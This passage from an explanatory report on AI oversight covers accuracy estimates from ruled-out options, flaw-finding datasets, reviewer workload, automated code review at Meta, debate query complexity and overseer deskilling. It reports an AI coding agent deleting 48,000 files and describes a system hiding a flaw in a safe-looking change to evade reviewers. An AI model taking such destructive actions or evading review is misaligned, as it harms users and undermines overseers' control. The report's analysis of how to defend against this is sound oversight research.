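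Suppose each question has K options, exactly one of which is right, and each option belongs to a different specialist. The overseer picks one specialist at random and asks whether their option is right. If it is, the overseer has found the right answer. If not, the specialist has ruled out one wrong option. Among the questions with a ruled-out option, the overseer calculates the share m where the model chose that option. The model's accuracy is A.

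1. If the model's answer is right, it can't be the ruled-out option.
2. If the model's answer is wrong, it is one of K − 1 wrong options. The ruled-out option is equally likely to be any of these, so the two match with probability 1 / (K − 1).
3. The model is wrong in a share 1 − A of cases, so m = (1 − A) / (K − 1).
4. Rearranging gives A = 1 − (K − 1) × m.

With four options, a model that picks the ruled-out option 10% of the time has an accuracy of 1 − 3 × 0.10 = 70%.

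The result depends on the assumption in the second step. If specialists could choose what to rule out, they might pick the most absurd option, which the model would also avoid. A model with 70% accuracy might then choose the ruled-out option only 3% of the time, and the formula would give an accuracy of 91%. Choosing the specialist at random prevents this. It also stops the model from gaming the test, as long as the model can't tell whom the overseer will ask, because every wrong answer is then equally risky. How much the specialists need to know therefore doesn't depend on how capable the model is.

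Specialists do have to be reliable about their own option. If they rejected it one time in ten when it was the right answer, the estimate in the example would fall from 70% to about 64%.

The method also needs more questions than an ordinary answer key. To be equally precise, it takes

1 + (K − 2) / A

ruled-out options for each known answer. For four options and 70% accuracy, that is about 3.9. But in one of the tests, a model had to sort Japanese financial reports into 16 industries and was right only about a fifth of the time. At that accuracy, it takes about 71 ruled-out options to match one known answer.

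On questions from medical licensing exams, scoring the small model GPT-5-nano with the ruled-out options gave an average accuracy of 92.7%, the same as scoring it with the full answer key. On a harder general exam, the averages were also close (77% against 78%), but the three runs with ruled-out options varied widely. Yin and colleagues generated the ruled-out options from known answers instead of asking specialists, so the tests confirm the formula but don't show that specialists can rule options out reliably.

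Yin and colleagues also used these estimates to choose between automatically designed ways of combining AI models, and the chosen designs beat standard hand-made ones on three tests. Training and selection need only an average score, but an overseer often has to accept or reject a particular answer. With four options, asking a single specialist exposes only half of the wrong answers, because the specialist's field must cover either the model's option or the right one. Asking all four specialists would settle each question, so people with narrow knowledge can together judge an answer that none of them could judge alone. This only works if the right answer is on the list and the fields don't overlap. Yin and colleagues suggest that engineers could similarly locate a fault in a large program by each confirming that it isn't in their own component.

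### Naming the actual error

Most sandwiching experiments only record whether the overseer reached the right verdict. But an overseer can reject a flawed solution for a bad reason, such as a harmless step that looks odd, and might then miss the same flaw elsewhere. To detect this, researchers need solutions whose errors experts have already identified.

*FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) provides five datasets of this kind. The datasets include model-written answers to difficult medical questions, correct and flawed solutions to graduate-level science problems, and arguments about whether programs are correct. One has expert notes on every sentence of answers about law, surgery and Lojban.

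The team asked each checker to say whether a solution was flawed and to identify the error. GPT-4o was about as good as several other models at spotting flawed science solutions, but clearly worse at identifying the errors in them. The table compares how well the best model and human experts identified errors.

| Material | Best model | Human experts |
|---|---|---|
| Answers to medical questions | 80% | 34% |
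| Sentences about surgery | 82% | 85% |
| Sentences about law | 82% | 59% |
| Sentences about Lojban | 87% | 87% |
| Arguments about programs | 77% | 60% |
| Arguments that reach the right verdict about a program for a wrong reason | 40% | 26% |

Both models and experts did worst when a faulty argument reached a true conclusion. This is a problem for an overseer who relies on a critic, because the critic can correctly identify a broken program but give the wrong reason.

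The human scores are rough. The medical figure comes from a single clinician, and some low scores may reflect disagreement between experts rather than mistakes. Another AI model checked whether each description matched the experts' own, and its judgements may have been biased towards some ways of describing an error.

The table also shows that in several of these fields the model was already at least as good as a single expert, which is a problem for sandwiching because the method needs experts who are better than the model. The answer keys are still useful, since several experts could take their time checking them. Researchers can also replace the human overseer with a weak model such as Llama 3.3, using a stronger model as the overseen system and the experts' notes as the answer key. Such an experiment can show whether a method helps a judge who lacks knowledge, but it leaves out the confirmation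 bias of a person who has already seen the answer, unless the model judge shares it.

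## Speed, volume and keeping skills up

An overseer who knows the field can still approve a wrong answer for lack of time. Overseers need to react before an action takes effect, read as much as the system produces, and find time to think about hard cases. The complaint that people are too slow to oversee AI mixes up these three needs. A faster system makes the first two harder to meet. It doesn't make a given hard case take longer to think through, but the overseer has to fit that thinking into the same working day. Suppose a reviewer has eight hours for 40 code changes, or 12 minutes each. If five of them need an hour each, the other 35 get about five minutes each.

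### Reacting before it is too late

Fadilpašić (2026), in *'I broke something'*, reports that an AI coding agent deleted 48,000 files in just over 100 seconds. At that rate, a person who took ten seconds to notice and stop it would lose nearly 5,000 files, and someone twice as quick would still lose more than 2,000. Faster reactions are a poor remedy here. What matters is whether

time to notice + time to decide + time to stop < time until the harm is permanent,

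and the right-hand side is much easier to change. If deleted files stayed in a holding folder for a day, the overseer would have a day.

*Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) describes a delay of this kind. Meta's system automatically approves some AI-written code changes, which join the company's code after a set delay. A person can still reject them during the delay, but this only helps if somebody checks. Delays also don't help when waiting causes the damage, as when a system is blocking a cyberattack, and some harms, such as a leak of medical records, can't be undone.

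Such cases may be rare enough for people to approve each one. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) estimates that 0.8% of the actions agents took through its public interface were irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. That is still about 8,000 actions in a sample of nearly a million. The estimate is rough because Claude classified the actions and looked at each one in isolation, so it could have missed harm that builds up over several steps.

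Anthropic also found that people supervise its coding agent differently as they gain experience. New users let it run without approving each action in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupt it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic takes this as a sign of active monitoring, which is plausible, though users make some interruptions only because the agent is slow or has stalled. But users who rely on interrupting the agent, rather than approving every action, have to react quickly.

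### Choosing what to read

If reviewers read a share c of the outputs and catch a share d of the errors in what they read, they catch c × d of all errors. Suppose a system produces 1,000 outputs, 50 of them wrong. If reviewers read 80% of the outputs and catch 60% of the errors in those, they catch 0.8 × 0.6 = 48% of all errors, which is 24, and miss 26.

Now the system produces 2,000 outputs with 100 errors, and the reviewers have no more time than before. They can read only 40% of the outputs, so they still catch 24 errors but now miss 76. If they skimmed twice as fast, they could cover 80% of the outputs, but they would catch more errors only if they still spotted more than 30% of those they came across.

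This assumes that reviewers pick outputs at random. If they pick the ones most likely to be wrong, replace c with the share of all errors that the chosen outputs contain. Meta has a model score the risk of every code change, which is meant to make that share large. Adams and colleagues give the example of flagging 10% of changes and catching 60% of those that cause incidents. In a test of a similar open tool, *DRS-OSS* (2025), the 30% of changes scored as riskiest included 86.4% of the truly risky ones.

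| What reviewers read | Share of errors it contains | Share of all errors caught if d = 60% |
|---|---|---|
| A random 10% | 10% | 6% |
| The riskiest 10%, by Meta's score | 60% | 36% |
| A random 30% | 30% | 18% |
| The riskiest 30%, by DRS-OSS | 86.4% | 52% |
| A random 80% | 80% | 48% |

Reading a well-chosen 30% of changes can therefore catch more errors than reading a random 80%. This comparison slightly overstates the benefit of the scores, since errors in risky changes may be harder to spot.

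A system that tries to get a flaw past its reviewers is a bigger problem, because it would put the flaw in a change that looks safe. Reviewers can guard against this by setting aside some time to read changes picked at random. If they read the 25% of changes that look riskiest, plus a random 5% of the total drawn from the rest, they have a 1 in 15 chance of reading a flaw in a safe-looking change. If there are ten such flaws in separate changes, the chance that they read at least one is about 50%.

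Meta has gone further and removed people from many low-risk reviews. Its system has approved and merged more than 331,000 changes. These changes caused incidents a fiftieth as often as other changes, and engineers reversed them a third as often. But the system picks the safest changes to review, so these figures are weak evidence about whether its review is as good as a human's.

### What happened to review when output doubled

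In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company set its engineers a target of merging twice as many pull requests, which are proposed code changes that a colleague normally reviews. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers there from January 2024 to April 2026. Monthly pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 to 44.3. The study's main estimate is that AI use accounts for a 1.46-fold increase and company-wide changes for the rest.

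Total volume grew 3.1 times while the number of reviewers grew 1.5 times, so each reviewer's load doubled.

| Share of pull requests with | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A written comment from a human reviewer | about 39% | about 21% |
| Human approval without a comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| An automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

The share of pull requests with a written comment fell by nearly half, much as the coverage formula predicts. The median reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month but silently approved roughly twice as many as before. Because the total had grown so much, about nine times as many pull requests as before had no human review. A reviewer can read carefully and approve without commenting, so comments are only a rough sign of attention.

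Careful review didn't get faster either. Before the surge, the slowest tenth of pull requests with a written comment took more than about 63 hours from first edit to merging. In 2026 the slowest tenth took more than about 73 hours. The company kept up by sending a smaller share of its changes through careful review.

Yet the share of pull requests that were reverts, which undo an earlier change, fell slightly. He and colleagues read this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality. That seems fair, but reviewers could still have missed more errors than before, because a revert happens only if someone notices a problem, traces it to a particular change and decides to undo it. For example, the revert rate would be 1% whether 4% of changes were faulty and people undid a quarter of them, or 5% were faulty and people undid a fifth. With fewer people reading the code, the chance of noticing a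 problem may well have fallen.

Developers can also repair a fault with a new change instead of a revert. Bug fixes per developer grew 2.6 times with AI use, compared with 1.8 times for all pull requests, but the data can't show whether those fixes were for old bugs or new ones. He and colleagues also compared AI-written changes with the same developers' other changes, and found that developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. Counting reverts also misses code that works today but will be hard to maintain.

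A better measure is how many missed errors come to light later. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) describes a Swedish trial of AI-supported breast screening in which reading workload fell by 44% and detection rose from 5.0 to 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women. The researchers also counted cancers that surfaced between screenings, and found 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI support and 1.76 without. So less human reading doesn't have to mean more missed errors, at least where the task is narrow and the follow-up is thorough.

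Thinner review extends beyond one company. In open-source AI research code, *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* finds fewer human comments per line on changes of every kind, including those with no trace of AI. AI reviewers can share the work, but a developer survey reported in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) found no sign that using them solved the volume problem. The interviews suggest that teams may adopt AI review because they already have too much to review.

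### How few judgments can be enough

Reviewers could also read much less of each output. In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) ask how little of a debate a judge has to read. They model the question under debate as a function f that turns an input of n bits (zeros and ones) into a yes or a no. The *debate query complexity* of f, DQC(f), is the smallest total number of bits a judge must read from the input and the transcript to be sure of the right answer when the honest debater plays well. The transcript can be any length.

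The method comes from the 2023 work on doubly-efficient debate, in which Alice writes out every step and Bob disputes one. Suppose the answer comes from a circuit of s logic gates, each combining two bits into one. The judge reads log₂ s bits to learn which gate Bob disputes, then three more bits for Alice's values for that gate and its two inputs, and checks whether the gate's value follows from the inputs. If Alice says that an AND gate with inputs 1 and 0 gives 1, she loses. The total is log₂ s + 3 bits, or about 23 for a circuit of a million gates, and doubling the number of gates adds one bit.

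The main theorem comes from using the same trick on the judge. In an ordinary debate, the judge may have to do a long calculation to reach a verdict. Here Alice writes out that calculation too, and Bob points to one faulty step. The result is

PSPACE/poly = { f : DQC(f) ≤ O(log n) }.

PSPACE/poly is PSPACE, the class from the original debate theorem, with the computer also given a polynomial-length hint that depends only on the input's length. For all these problems, the amount the judge reads grows only with the logarithm of the input's length.

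No method can let the judge read far fewer bits. A judge who reads ℓ bits, choosing each one based on what it has read so far, can look in fewer than 2^ℓ places across all possible debates. If every one of the n input bits can matter, ℓ must be at least log₂ n, which is about 20 for a million bits. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give 20 as the practical figure, but that is closer to the minimum. If the judge's calculation needs n² gates, the method requires reading about 43 bits, which is still tiny.

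Most of those bits only specify where to look, and the judge checks only one gate. Like the 2018 theorem, this one assumes debaters with unlimited computing power, so Bob always finds the mistake. It also leaves out human judgment, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues list as an open problem. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) includes human judgment as a black box and looks for debates that rarely consult it.

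Overseers may not have time to make even one judgment per output. Meta's automated reviewer has handled 25,000 changes in a day. A person who spent one minute judging each change would need 52 eight-hour days to get through them, so overseers would still have to choose which outputs to debate.

### When the system does the practising

Overseers may also get worse at the job. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* (July 2026) argues that overseeing a system takes competence, which people keep up by practising, and that the system now does the work that used to be their practice. On this view, improving the system makes its overseer less competent. A lawyer who reviews AI-drafted contracts for two years, instead of writing them, may become worse at noticing what a contract leaves out. Bainbridge made a similar point about industrial automation in "Ironies of Automation", as *Collaborative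 Work with Highly Automated Marine Navigation Systems* recounts.

The article goes too far when it concludes that oversight becomes a mere signature once the overseer can't do the work unaided. Judging work and producing it are partly separate skills, and someone can lose one faster than the other. Much of the article's evidence also concerns other things, such as rising AI benchmark scores and pilots who defer to automated prompts. Researchers can measure whether people lose skill, and the results so far are mixed.

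The clearest measurements come from colonoscopy, where AI highlights possible growths on the doctor's screen. In a Polish study that Sánchez reviews, doctors working without AI found adenomas (growths that can become cancer) in 28.4% of examinations before AI came into routine use and in 22.4% afterwards. This was a before-and-after comparison, so other changes may have contributed to the drop.

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 examinations. The table shows how often the doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

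| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group was clearly better or worse afterwards than at the start. But the plausible range for the experienced doctors includes a fall to about 23%, so the trial can't rule out a substantial loss. The Polish doctors were also still using AI in other examinations when their performance was measured, whereas the Norwegian ones had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss may fade once doctors stop using AI. In both countries, the doctors kept doing the procedure themselves, which gave them more practice than an overseer gets from only reading finished work.

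People who are still learning may be more at risk, depending on how they use the AI. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes an experiment by Shen and Tamkin in which software engineers learned a new programming library. Those with AI help scored 17% lower on a later quiz and weren't significantly faster. By contrast, in Contractor and Reyes's study of 211 people, unaided test scores rose after participants had used an assistant, mostly among those who asked it to explain concepts. In a logic-puzzle experiment by Wu, Belem and Fu, reported in *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people who had asked for AI help did worse once it was gone. Participants in all three studies chose how to use the AI, so weaker learners may have relied on it more.

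Aviation is often cited as a warning that automation erodes skills, though its evidence is less direct. According to *Leans Illusion in Hexapod Simulator Facilitates Erroneous Responses to Artificial Horizon*, over 60% of the accidents in one analysis involved errors in manual flying, often around the time automation handed over control. That doesn't show that the pilots' skills had declined. The official report on Air France flight 447, which crashed in 2009, lists a lack of training in manual flying at high altitude as a contributing cause, which suggests that the pilots had never learned the skill rather than lost it. Regulators nevertheless tell airlines to have pilots practise flying by hand, as *AI-induced deskilling in orthopedic surgery* notes, and the World Economic Forum article proposes similar practice for office workers.

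Practice takes time away from reviewing. Reviewers who read 40% of outputs and catch 60% of the errors in them catch 24% of all errors. If they spend an eighth of their hours working without AI, they can read only 35% of outputs, and must catch about 69% of the errors in those to still catch 24% overall. Nobody seems to have measured whether practice helps that much. An employer could test reviewers on work with known errors before and after a few months of practice.
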